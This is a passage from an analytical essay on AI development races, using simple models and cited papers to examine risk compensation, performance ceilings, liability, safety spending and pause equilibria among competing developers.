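The two developers in the very decisive contest (k = 5) start at a performance of 77.8 and can raise it very little. Nearly all of the improvement therefore goes into safety, and their risk falls by about 38 points. The pair that pays for harm to outsiders raises its performance from 30 to 60, and its risk does not change.

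But the careful pair is still the safest in the table, so the result is not a reason to make developers less careful. The improvement helps the reckless developers most because they started with so much risk. Liability and safety research therefore partly substitute for each other. Making both developers pay for harm lowers risk by 30 percentage points when a is 0.01, but by only 10 when a is 0.005. Once a falls to 0.00375, both pairs are at the ceiling with a 30% risk, and liability makes no difference until someone raises the ceiling.

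### Ceilings that come on gradually

A hard limit makes the change at the ceiling look more abrupt than it probably is. A simple formula for a ceiling that performance approaches but never quite reaches is

performance = M·r/(r + h),

where r is the risk a developer accepts. The number h is the risk at which it reaches half of M. A safety improvement lowers h, because the developer then needs less risk for the same performance.

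The developers still stop where the gain from more performance matches the loss of safety. In the original illustration, 1% more risk brought 1% more performance. Now it brings only h/(r + h) percent, so the balance becomes

1.5 × h/(r + h) = r/(1 − r),

which rearranges to r² + 2.5hr − 1.5h = 0. With h = 0.1, the risk is 28.2% and performance is 74% of M. If researchers halve h to 0.05 and performance stays the same, the risk halves too, to 14.1%. But the developers use some of the improvement to raise performance to 81% of M, and the risk falls only to 21.8%. They keep about 45% of the possible gain in safety and spend the rest.

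| h before and after | Risk before | Risk after | Risk after if performance stayed the same | Share of the possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.5 | 50% | 44.3% | 25% | 23% |
| 0.1 to 0.05 | 28.2% | 21.8% | 14.1% | 45% |
| 0.01 to 0.005 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 54% |

When h is very large, the curve is almost a straight line over the relevant range, and the risk approaches the earlier 60% whatever researchers do. When h is small, the developers are close to the maximum and keep more of the safety gain, but never all of it. Even for tiny values of h, halving h cuts the risk by about 29% rather than 50%. The simple account above is therefore weaker for a gradual ceiling, which has no point beyond which safety improvements work in full.

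Competition has little effect on the share of the possible risk reduction that developers keep. For a developer with no rival, halving h from 0.1 lowers the risk from 23.2% to 17.9%, which is 45% of the possible reduction. For two developers in fierce competition (k = 5), it lowers the risk from 40.8% to 32.1%, which is 43%.

### When an improvement makes things worse

In all these cases an improvement left the risk where it was or lowered it. It can also raise it, and this takes only a small change to the illustration. Suppose each developer has an existing business worth 20, which it keeps whether it wins or loses but which a disaster would destroy. Having something to protect makes the developers more careful, and without a ceiling they settle at

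r = 0.6 − 0.8 × 20a.

Halving a from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the risk from 44% to 52%, because performance more than doubles, from 44 to 104. The developers take less care to protect their existing business because it matters much less next to a system of performance 104 than next to one of performance 44. With a performance ceiling of 40, halving a would cut the risk from 40% to 20%, as before.

Philip Trammell's essay *Notes on risk compensation* explains the logic using a single lab with no rivals. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The chance that everyone survives is e^(−C/S). The lab values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without the system, and values a catastrophe at zero. One more unit of capability raises the lab's payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival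 by a proportion 1/S. The lab chooses the C at which these proportions are equal, which is S − k, or deploys nothing if S is below k.

If S doubles, the lab wants C + k to double as well. If k is zero, C doubles and the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work people do, so compensation is full. If k is positive, C more than doubles, so survival becomes less likely and compensation is more than full. Compensation is partial only if k is negative, which means that the lab regards life without AI as worse than the catastrophe. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

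The results so far assume that capability can rise without limit. Trammell then adds a maximum, and the results change as we would expect from the illustration. The table uses k = 1 and a maximum capability of 4.

| Safety work S | Capability chosen | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% |
| 40 | 4 | 90% |

Survival gets less likely until the lab reaches the maximum, and more likely after that. Trammell thinks aviation went through both phases. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight. He makes a similar guess about heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger puts most people off. A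 version as safe as alcohol might eventually attract more users than alcohol and kill more people.

So he expects more than full compensation when the catastrophe would be worse than life without the technology and developers are far below the performance level they would choose if safety were no concern. In practice, he thinks compensation is usually only partial, because one of these conditions often fails and people take time to react to a safer technology.

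Modeling Cooperation is more doubtful that safety improvements backfire. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins, and the group calls it highly unlikely in practice. In the example with the existing business, the improvement also works at every level, but the ordinary contest rule applies, and having something to lose was enough to make the improvement backfire. The damage there is limited, however, because the risk can never rise above the 60% that developers with nothing to protect would run anyway.

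### Safer weapons and bolder states

A safety improvement can do much more harm when developers choose between a few distinct versions of a technology, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. In that model, a state's knowledge limits what it can deploy. Until a state reaches level 3 and masters the technology, it risks causing a disaster each time it deploys the most capable version it can. The draft calls this chance "full implementation risk", and it calls the smaller chance from deploying a version one step below that "partial implementation risk". Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race and 0 if it wins, where e is its enmity towards its rival.

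In the draft's main example, e is 0.3, and one state has reached level 2 while the other is still at level 1. Partial implementation risk is 5%. A level 1 version fails harmlessly 50% of the time, and a level 2 version does so 5% of the time. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. The states change their behavior at the earlier thresholds of about 20% and 17%. Solving the draft's equations with these values gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster.

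| Full implementation risk | What the states deploy while one is ahead | What they deploy once level | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Nothing | The weaker version | 3.7% |
| 19% | Leader: the weaker version. Laggard: nothing | The most capable version | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both: the most capable version they can | The most capable version | 17.1% |
| 10% | The same | The same | 10.7% |
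| 6% | The same | The same | 6.4% |

The rows of the table, from top to bottom, show the stages of a safety programme. When full implementation risk is 25%, the most capable version is too dangerous to use, and the states mostly wait until one of them has mastered the technology. Once that version is somewhat safer, they start using it. Each dangerous attempt now carries less risk, but the states make many more of them, so the total risk more than quadruples by the time full implementation risk has fallen to 16%. After that, both states are already deploying everything they can and have no bolder option left, so each further safety improvement lowers the total risk.

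The leader's fear of its rival makes the jump larger. A leader that expects caution once the other state catches up can wait. If it expects both states to use the most capable version at that point, letting the rival catch up is worse, so it deploys something early to end the race before that happens.

Even the last row is worse than the first, partly because the set-up keeps the weaker version's risk at 5% throughout. Research that made powerful systems safer would probably make weaker ones safer too, so the total could fall further. When there are several equilibria, the draft always reports the one with the lowest risk, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse than these figures.

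Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this for states that are level with each other (Proposition 1). If the weaker version works moderately well and is safe enough, the total risk rises with full implementation risk up to a threshold, where it drops to a lower value and stays there. With the settings above, the total climbs to about 22% and then drops to about 9%. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of settings. They find that the proposition also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

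The same improvement makes the race safer when enmity is higher. If e is 0.6 instead of 0.3, losing is so bad that both states already deploy the most capable version they can at a full implementation risk of 25%, and the race has a 26.7% chance of ending in disaster. Lowering full implementation risk to 16% reduces this chance to 17.1%, whereas it raised the chance from 3.7% to 17.1% for the milder rivals. Bitter rivals are never safer than mild ones in this model, but safety research is more likely to help them, for the same reason that it helped the careless developers above.

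The draft applies this to robotic weapons. It argues that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous ones because they fear terrible mistakes if no human is involved. Partial advances in safety might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough while large risks remain. This worry is plausible, but it depends on the claim that fear of accidents is what restrains them now. If the weapons don't work well enough yet, better safety would change less.

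### What drivers do when their cars become safer

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from driving. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that the rules had not reduced road deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, according to the summary in *'The Peltzman Effect' aka 'Offsetting Behaviour'* (2023). In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that his research assistant compared actual deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without seat belts and found no benefit. They then looked for a change in how people drove.

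Peltzman's result was controversial from the start. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Those studies are consistent with Peltzman's own figures. It is harder to establish whether other road users were harmed as a result. Peltzman's answer relied on national trends in deaths, which many things besides safety rules can affect.

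Stock-car racing offers a cleaner test than ordinary driving because the same drivers race on the same tracks year after year, whereas road conditions, weather and laws vary too much between places for easy comparison (Insurance Journal, *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007). In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) analysed NASCAR race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, as reported in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Because drivers who enter only a few races could distort the averages, they also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that these drivers also had more accidents as their cars became safer.

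The extra recklessness was not enough to increase injuries. If 10% safer means a 10% lower chance of injury per accident, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, injuries fall by about 8%. The extra recklessness therefore cancels roughly a fifth of the safety improvement.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single large change, the HANS device, which holds a driver's head and neck in place during a crash. According to Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, Sobel and Nesbit's data did not cover its introduction. Pope and Tollison compared races and found more accidents on the track after the rule requiring the device, and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to a 2021 book quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

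An anonymous reader of the 2023 blog post objects that NASCAR changed many other things in the same years. New rules altered the cars' aerodynamics and how closely drivers followed each other, and races came to resemble a series of sprints. Any of these changes could cause more crashes. The objection is more serious for Pope and Tollison, who rely on one change at one time, than for Sobel and Nesbit, who could draw on two decades of improvements.

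Formula One drivers seem to have compensated more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that drivers fully offset the safety changes of 1963 to 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Trammell regards the NASCAR evidence as especially strong. He suggests that concern for safety keeps racing drivers, who have a win at stake, further below their limit than ordinary motorists or airline pilots. The direction of the effect fits his theory, but the size fits less well, because his simple model predicts full compensation or worse for people far from their limit, and Sobel and Nesbit found compensation of about a fifth. The racing studies are better evidence that risk compensation exists than that it cancels safety improvements, and none shows that safer cars led to more driver injuries.

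A head restraint also differs from the safety improvements in the AI models because it makes a crash less harmful only to the driver. It does nothing for a mechanic in the pit lane, so extra crashes shift harm onto other people. A safety improvement in the illustration is more like better brakes, because it makes the disaster itself less likely, for both developers and outsiders.

Trammell notes that drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer and change their habits, so a study soon after a new rule can miss the response. Sweden saw something like the reverse in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to the right. Building Speed reports that insurance claims were 40% lower for six weeks, while the change felt dangerous, and then returned to normal.

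### Improvements that developers can't turn into performance

Developers compensate for a safety improvement by building stronger systems only if the improvement also makes those systems safer. Suppose researchers halve the risk from systems with performance of 60 or less, but stronger systems remain as dangerous as before. Even with no performance ceiling, both developers stay at 60, and the risk falls from 60% to 30%. Either could build a system with performance 61, but one more point of performance is not worth a 61% risk. An improvement that covers only weaker systems therefore limits performance much as a ceiling would.

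Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, safety work that helps moderately capable systems but not the more capable ones that developers are holding back out of fear. Stafford and colleagues give similar advice about weapons, and add that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results with rival powers until they have made a powerful technology much safer, not just slightly safer. Both recommendations assume that researchers can tell in advance which systems a method will work for. That seems hard in AI, where methods developed on today's models often become the starting point for work on the next ones. Trammell also sees a case for working on the most capable systems, because fewer people may be doing so.

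Mistaken beliefs can also reduce risk. Suppose a falls to 0.005 but the developers think it has only fallen to 0.006. Without a ceiling, they stop at a performance of 100 and the risk is 50% instead of 60%. Trammell therefore prefers safety work that people underrate, though he points out that a lab can't use a method it doesn't know about.

A ceiling may also move after an improvement. Modeling Cooperation warns that its model ignores the possibility that safety research helps people develop technologies that raise the ceiling. The illustration shows how much this could matter when the ceiling starts at 40, the risk starts at 40%, and researchers halve a.

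| Ceiling after the research | Risk after the research |
|---|---|
| 40 | 20% |
| 60 | 30% |
| 80 | 40% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 120 or more | 60% |

If the research also raises the ceiling by half, it loses half of its benefit. If it doubles the ceiling, it has no benefit, and if it raises the ceiling further, it does harm. Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation in this situation, though probably less than when companies are far below the boundary. That would be right if safety research mostly lowers the danger and raises the ceiling only a little.

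Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, may have had two effects. Trammell suggests that by making models more reliable, it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. In the illustration, this is a move up towards an existing ceiling. He distinguishes this from the possibility that the method itself made more advanced capabilities achievable, which would raise the ceiling. An observer who sees only that models have become more reliable and more capable can't easily tell which has happened.

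## What developers still compete over at the ceiling

At a binding ceiling, accepting more risk no longer improves performance. But safety also takes money and time, and developers held to the same performance can still save on both. A developer may spend too little on testing, or skip it to reach the market first.

### Safety that costs money

Take the illustration with a ceiling of 20, where both developers run a 20% risk. Suppose each can spend an amount m on safety, which lowers the risk of its own system to 0.2·e^(−m). Spending is in the same units as the prize, and a developer has to pay before it knows whether it will win. It can now expect to earn

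½ × 20 × (1 − 0.2·e^(−m)) − m.

| Spending by each developer | Risk of disaster | Each developer's expected earnings | Social value (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.69 | 10% | 8.3 | 14.6 |
| 1.39 | 5% | 8.1 | 15.2 |
| 2.08 | 2.5% | 7.7 | 14.8 |

Developers stop adding safety spending when the risk of disaster falls to 10%. At a risk of r, a little more spending is worth 10r per unit to a developer, because the developer wins half the time and then has 20 to lose. The extra spending stops paying for itself when 10r = 1. When D = 1, outsiders also lose 20 in a disaster, so the same spending is worth 20r to everyone combined, and the best risk is 5%. In general, a developer counts only 1/(1 + D) of the total benefit.

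The gap between 10% and 5% comes entirely from harm to outsiders, and making the winner liable for that harm would close it. But when safety costs money, the number of developers can still affect the risk, even at a binding ceiling. A developer with no rival is certain to use the safety it pays for, so it spends until the risk is 5%. With four developers, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so spending isn't worth it for any of them and the risk stays at 20%.

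The option to spend also weakens the effect of safety improvements. Halving a lowers the risk of a system of performance 20 from 20% to 10% before any spending. But developers already spend enough to bring the risk down to 10%, so they stop spending and the final risk stays the same. This is risk compensation again, but developers turn the improvement into savings instead of performance. A second halving does lower the risk, to 5%, because there is no spending left to cut. Improvements that make spending more effective work better. If each unit of spending had the effect of two, both developers would still spend 0.69 and the risk would fall to 5%.

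This example is too optimistic about powerful systems because it assumes that a unit of spending removes the same share of the risk from any system. With a ceiling of 40, the developers would have twice as much to lose and would spend until the risk was 5%, so a higher ceiling would make the race safer. That conclusion seems doubtful if stronger systems are harder to make safe.

### Buying safety and performance with compute

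Jensen and colleagues include that difficulty in their model. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. These produce

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly extra compute raises safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe, so it represents the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up to make its system safer.

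The chance of winning, q, is a developer's share of total performance, as in the illustration. The winner earns 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every developer d. If σ is the chance that no disaster happens, a developer's payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − price of compute × (X_s + X_p).

In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, and in a second version only the winner can.

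Cheaper compute leads developers to buy more of it for both purposes, and doubling both amounts multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developers start at 80% safety. If θ is 2, doubling lowers safety to 74%, because the stronger system creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, safety rises to 83%. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. They observed this pattern when they solved the model by computer for many parameter values, but they did not prove it.

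It remains unclear whether AI safety can keep up with performance. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size, which suggests that it can. But a model that refuses harmful requests may not avoid disasters, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does.

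Their model has no performance ceiling, and adding one would change the result. Developers at the ceiling have no use for more performance compute, so cheaper compute can only increase safety, whatever the value of θ. If θ is high, a falling price would make the race more dangerous until developers reach the ceiling, and safer after that.

Something similar happens in the original model when only one developer gets cheap compute. A small subsidy can lower safety, but a large enough one pushes the chance of disaster towards zero, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about winning and puts its compute into safety. Jensen and colleagues note that this need not hold if developers value performance for its own sake, since the favoured one would then keep using compute to improve performance. It couldn't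 do so once its performance reached a ceiling.

With smaller subsidies, it is harder to know which developer to support. When the safety tax is fairly high, it is better to support the more productive developer, because a clear lead relieves the pressure on it. Supporting the more careful developer isn't reliably safer. If that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the subsidy often lowers safety. In some versions of the model, this is partly because the less careful rival cuts corners to keep up.

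### The advantage of arriving first

Even when performance has a ceiling, developers can still compete to reach it first. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, the first company may gain market share, the best talent and data, and the ability to set industry standards. Rivals that reach the same performance later may be unable to take these advantages away.

Suppose both developers in the illustration have a system of performance 20, and testing would cut its risk from 20% to 10%. Testing takes time, so if only one developer tests, the other gets to market first and has a 75% chance of winning.

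| Developer 1's earnings, developer 2's earnings | Developer 2 tests | Developer 2 skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 tests | 9, 9 | 4.5, 12 |
| Developer 1 skips testing | 12, 4.5 | 8, 8 |

Both developers skip the tests, so the risk is 20% and each earns 8 instead of 9. A much smaller head start would have the same effect. Once skipping raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to a little over 56%, it is the better choice whatever the rival does.

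These developers decide once, while the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, can change their speed at any moment. Their speed ranges from zero (a pause) to one (racing). The safety threshold, above which they are in danger, rises at a fixed speed g, below one. Until a disaster ends all profits, a firm earns e^(uC₁ − vC₂) at each moment, where C₁ is its own capability and C₂ is its rival's. The rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit is u, and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it is v.

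Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard, the chance of disaster per year, compares with two cutoffs. A leader at the threshold can avoid the hazard by advancing only as fast as safety improves, but this slows its profit growth by (1 − g)u a year. If its rival will race whatever happens, slowing down is worth it only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)u. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader gets back (1 − g)v, because the rival then reduces the leader's profit less quickly. Slowing down is then worth it when the hazard exceeds the lower cutoff of (1 − g)(u − v).

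For example, let u be 40% a year, v 20%, the discount rate 30%, and g one half. The two cutoffs are then 20% and 10%. The next table gives each firm's payoff, measured in years of its current profit, when all firms start at the threshold and the hazard is the same however far above the threshold they go.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both keep pace with safety | What can happen in equilibrium |
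|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | They race |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Either |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | They keep pace |

At a hazard of 15%, both firms prefer to keep pace with safety research, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less by slowing down to match it. If g rises to three quarters, the cutoffs fall to 5% and 10%, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium at 15%.

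Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If they are already above the threshold, restraint means pausing until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With these numbers and a hazard of 15%, two firms that are level will pause only if safety catches up in less than about a year. At a hazard of 25%, they will wait up to about two years.

Secrecy makes firms hold back in fewer cases. Suppose a firm sees its rival's models only after a fixed delay. Under the paper's formula, the firms can keep pace at a hazard of 15% if the delay is less than about three years. At 11%, the limit is about six months, because the firms gain so little from keeping pace that even a small secret lead is worth more. A shorter delay doesn't guarantee restraint here, because joint racing is also an equilibrium.

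### A limit on speed or a limit on level

Unlike a performance ceiling, the maximum speed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* limits how fast firms advance but not how far they can go. So if they race with a constant hazard, a disaster is certain eventually. Only a maximum speed at or below the speed of safety research, which is 0.5 in the example, stops firms from getting further ahead of safety.

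A ceiling on the level of performance, by contrast, eventually ends the danger because safety can catch up. Suppose the firms start at the threshold and can advance only as far as two years of racing would take them. They reach the ceiling after two years, when safety is halfway there, and safety catches up after four. If the hazard is 15% a year, the chance of disaster over those four years is 45%. If the ceiling were half as far above the threshold, safety would catch up after two years and the chance would be 26%.

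A ceiling on performance makes any lead temporary, because the other firm eventually reaches the same maximum. That should weaken the incentive to race, although not by much if customers stay with the firm they chose first. A limit on how fast performance improves can complement the ceiling. If danger grows with the gap between performance and safety, firms that approach the ceiling slowly run less risk on the way.

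### How far firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so once both have stopped, they keep their profits and there is no more risk.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the final level of the technology lies between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to freeze at the current level. Up to the upper bound, more progress adds more to a firm's profit than the hazard takes away. Beyond it, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

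In one of the paper's examples, two firms divide a prize that grows with their technology. A firm that is one unit ahead gets about 73% of its prize, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. If the prize grows at a moderate rate, the bounds are at 1.9 and 3.5 units. The chance of a disaster before the firms stop is about 44% at the lower bound and 78% at the upper one. A performance ceiling at one unit would stop them earlier and reduce the chance to 22%. Only new development is dangerous in this model, so the risk ends when the firms reach the ceiling.

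At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and examine two obstacles, slow detection and distrust.

When firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. In the paper's main numerical example, this happens if the average delay is longer than 15 periods, which is very long given that disasters average one per period. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers the other to stop first.

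Distrust is worse. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the average delay is two periods, the formulas give three outcomes:

- When a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever.
- Above 17%, stopping first can pay, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust rises. At a belief of 50%, the chance is at most about 4%.

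The thresholds are low partly because the hazard is extreme. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster whenever that belief is below about 38%. Firms need more trust when the technology is less dangerous because they have less to lose by continuing to race.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down. The model resembles competition at a ceiling because firms compete over when they reach AGI, not over how powerful a system to build.

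They find that each firm expects to gain from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In UChicago News, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A small change to the illustration has the same effect. Keep the ceiling at 20, with no spending on safety, and suppose a disaster costs every firm 20, including any firm that has left the race. With n firms, each can expect

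0.8 × 20/n − 0.2 × 20 = 16/n − 4.

A single firm expects to gain 12, and two firms expect to gain 4 each. Four firms each expect to break even, and five each expect to lose 0.8. But a firm that leaves while the others continue expects to lose 4, so all five stay. If each firm would lose 40 in a disaster instead of 20, the break-even number of firms falls from four to two, and still no firm leaves.

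In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives if the industry is smaller than the critical size, but raise it in larger industries, where the firms would rather AGI never arrived.

One firm can sometimes improve matters by committing to a slower and safer approach. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and every firm may end up better off. A cautious public project can have a similar effect. Such a commitment is hard to make believable, because a firm that persuades its rivals to slow down can then gain by speeding up.

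*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which firms or states deploy as early as possible even though they expect a net loss. The region grows with the risk of catastrophe, because those who come second also suffer the catastrophe, but have no chance at the prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, greater danger encourages firms to hold back.

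The disagreement is mostly about whether one firm's restraint can reduce the danger. In the example with five firms, the risk is 20% whether or not one of them leaves, so fear gives it no reason to leave. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows to the pace of safety removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead of its rival, and the rival may then slow down too. Slowing down is therefore more valuable when the danger is greater. A race among many companies in several countries seems closer to the five-firm example, while a race between two companies that watch each other closely seems closer to the one in the paper.

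A firm's decision to stop also depends on whether the danger continues afterward. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous once it exists. Firms then stop only when going further would increase the danger by a large amount compared with the danger they already face. Firms in more danger have less reason to be careful, because they may lose everything anyway. If the discount rate is 0.1 and each further step adds 0.02 to the hazard, a firm needs a 10% gain in profit to justify another step when the hazard is already 0.1, but only a 5% gain when it is already 0.3.

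### When the ceiling keeps rising

The ceiling has been fixed in the discussion so far. If it rises as knowledge grows, developers may always stay at the maximum and deploy the systems they understand least, as states can in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Suppose the performance ceiling is 20 this year, and a newly possible system carries a 20% risk that falls to 10% after a year of study. A developer can deploy the newest system or last year's, which is weaker but better understood.

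If the ceiling rises by 10% a year, last year's system has a performance of 18.2. Each developer earns 8.2 if both use last year's system, and 8.0 if both use the newest. If only one uses the newest, it earns 8.4 and the other earns 7.8. Both therefore use the newest, and the risk is 20% every year.

| Yearly rise of the ceiling | What each developer chooses | Best for the two developers | Best for everyone (D = 1) |
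|---|---|---|---|
| Less than about 8% | Last year's system | Last year's | Last year's |
| About 8% to 12.5% | The newest system | Last year's | Last year's |
| 12.5% to 33% | The newest system | The newest | Last year's |
| More than 33% | The newest system | The newest | The newest |

Developers give up much less by being cautious when the ceiling stops rising. They can study the same system for another year without falling behind what is possible, although they may still lose customers by being late. If the ceiling is rising quickly, the same delay leaves them with a clearly worse product.

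The developers' own research often raises the ceiling. A developer that discovers how to build a stronger system is alone at the new maximum until its rival catches up, so the two race to each new ceiling even if they spend most of their time at one. The safety of this race depends on whether knowledge about risk improves as fast as performance. In the illustration, if the ceiling rises by 25% a year and researchers lower a by 10% a year, the risk at the ceiling grows from 20% to 32% in four years. It reaches 60% after a little over nine years, when the ceiling no longer limits the developers.

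### Competing on price, reach or safety

Developers whose systems perform equally well can still compete in other ways, such as by cutting prices. Lower prices are good for buyers but leave developers with less profit to lose in a disaster. In the example where developers spend money on safety, suppose price competition lowers the winner's prize from 20 to 10. A developer now gains too little from avoiding a disaster to spend anything on safety, so the risk returns to 20%. The best level of risk is still 5%, because the system is worth as much as before and buyers keep more of its value.

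Developers may also compete on reach, by offering the same system to more people or for more purposes. Jensen and colleagues give the example of extending a self-driving mode from highways to city streets, which makes the car more useful without improving the underlying technology, but also makes safety harder to achieve. Even when a system's performance has reached a ceiling, developers can therefore increase risk by deploying it more widely.

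Competition on safety would help the most. Suppose buyers can see each system's risk and prefer the safer one, so that a developer's chance of winning depends on its safety, 1 − r, raised to a power k. In the spending example, the developers then stop at a risk of

r = 1/(10 + 5k).

If buyers ignore safety, k is 0 and the risk is 10%, as before. At k = 2 the risk is 5%, which happens to be the best level for everyone when D = 1. Competition here has the same effect that liability would, but if buyers were even more sensitive to risk, developers would spend more on safety than it was worth.

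This works only if buyers can observe safety before they choose. If they can't, a developer that pays for more testing has to charge more for a product that looks no safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may be a favourable case, since few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and very safe. In their model, the safety tax can then be small or even negative. Ordinary crashes happen often enough for buyers to learn about them from accident records, but a rare disaster leaves no such record until it happens, so buyers would have to rely on tests or inspections.

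Buyers must also care about harm to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites recommendation algorithms and addictive content as a warning, because both spread widely despite healthy competition between companies. The survey asserts this link without testing it, but the example is reasonable. Advertisers pay for much of that content and have little reason to move to a platform that is better for users or society.

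## Leaders and laggards under a shared ceiling

The two developers in the illustration have been identical so far. Suppose instead that the leader's danger stays at a = 0.01 and the laggard's is 0.02. A system of performance 30 then carries a 30% risk if the leader builds it and a 60% risk if the laggard does.

Each developer still raises its performance until the gain from another 1% matches the loss of safety. A developer that already wins most of the time has less to gain, so the stopping point now depends on its rival's chance of winning:

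r/(1 − r) = 1 + rival's chance of winning.

Without a ceiling, the leader stops at a performance of 57.5 and the laggard at 31.1. The laggard accepts more risk than the leader and still has a much weaker system. The last column shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, whoever wins.

| Ceiling M | Leader's performance | Laggard's performance | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's risk | Laggard's risk | Total risk |
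|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 31.1 | 65% | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| 50 | 50 | 30.9 | 62% | 50% | 62% | 55% |
| 40 | 40 | 30.5 | 57% | 40% | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

A ceiling of 30 nearly halves the leader's risk, but total risk falls only from 59% to 45%. If the leader still won 65% of the time, total risk would be about 40%. The additional five percentage points or so come from the riskier developer winning more often.

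The ceiling of 30 barely affects the laggard's choice. With the leader at 30, the laggard would stop at 30 anyway, so any ceiling between 30 and 57.5 restrains only the leader. The laggard's risk falls substantially only when the ceiling drops below 30.

The two developers also disagree about the ceiling. Equal rivals both earn more with a ceiling between 40 and 60 than with none. When one developer is ahead, a ceiling of 30 cuts the leader's expected earnings from 15.9 to 10.5 and raises the laggard's from 4.1 to 6.0. The leader gains almost nothing from any ceiling that binds it, so it has a reason to oppose a ceiling that the laggard would welcome.

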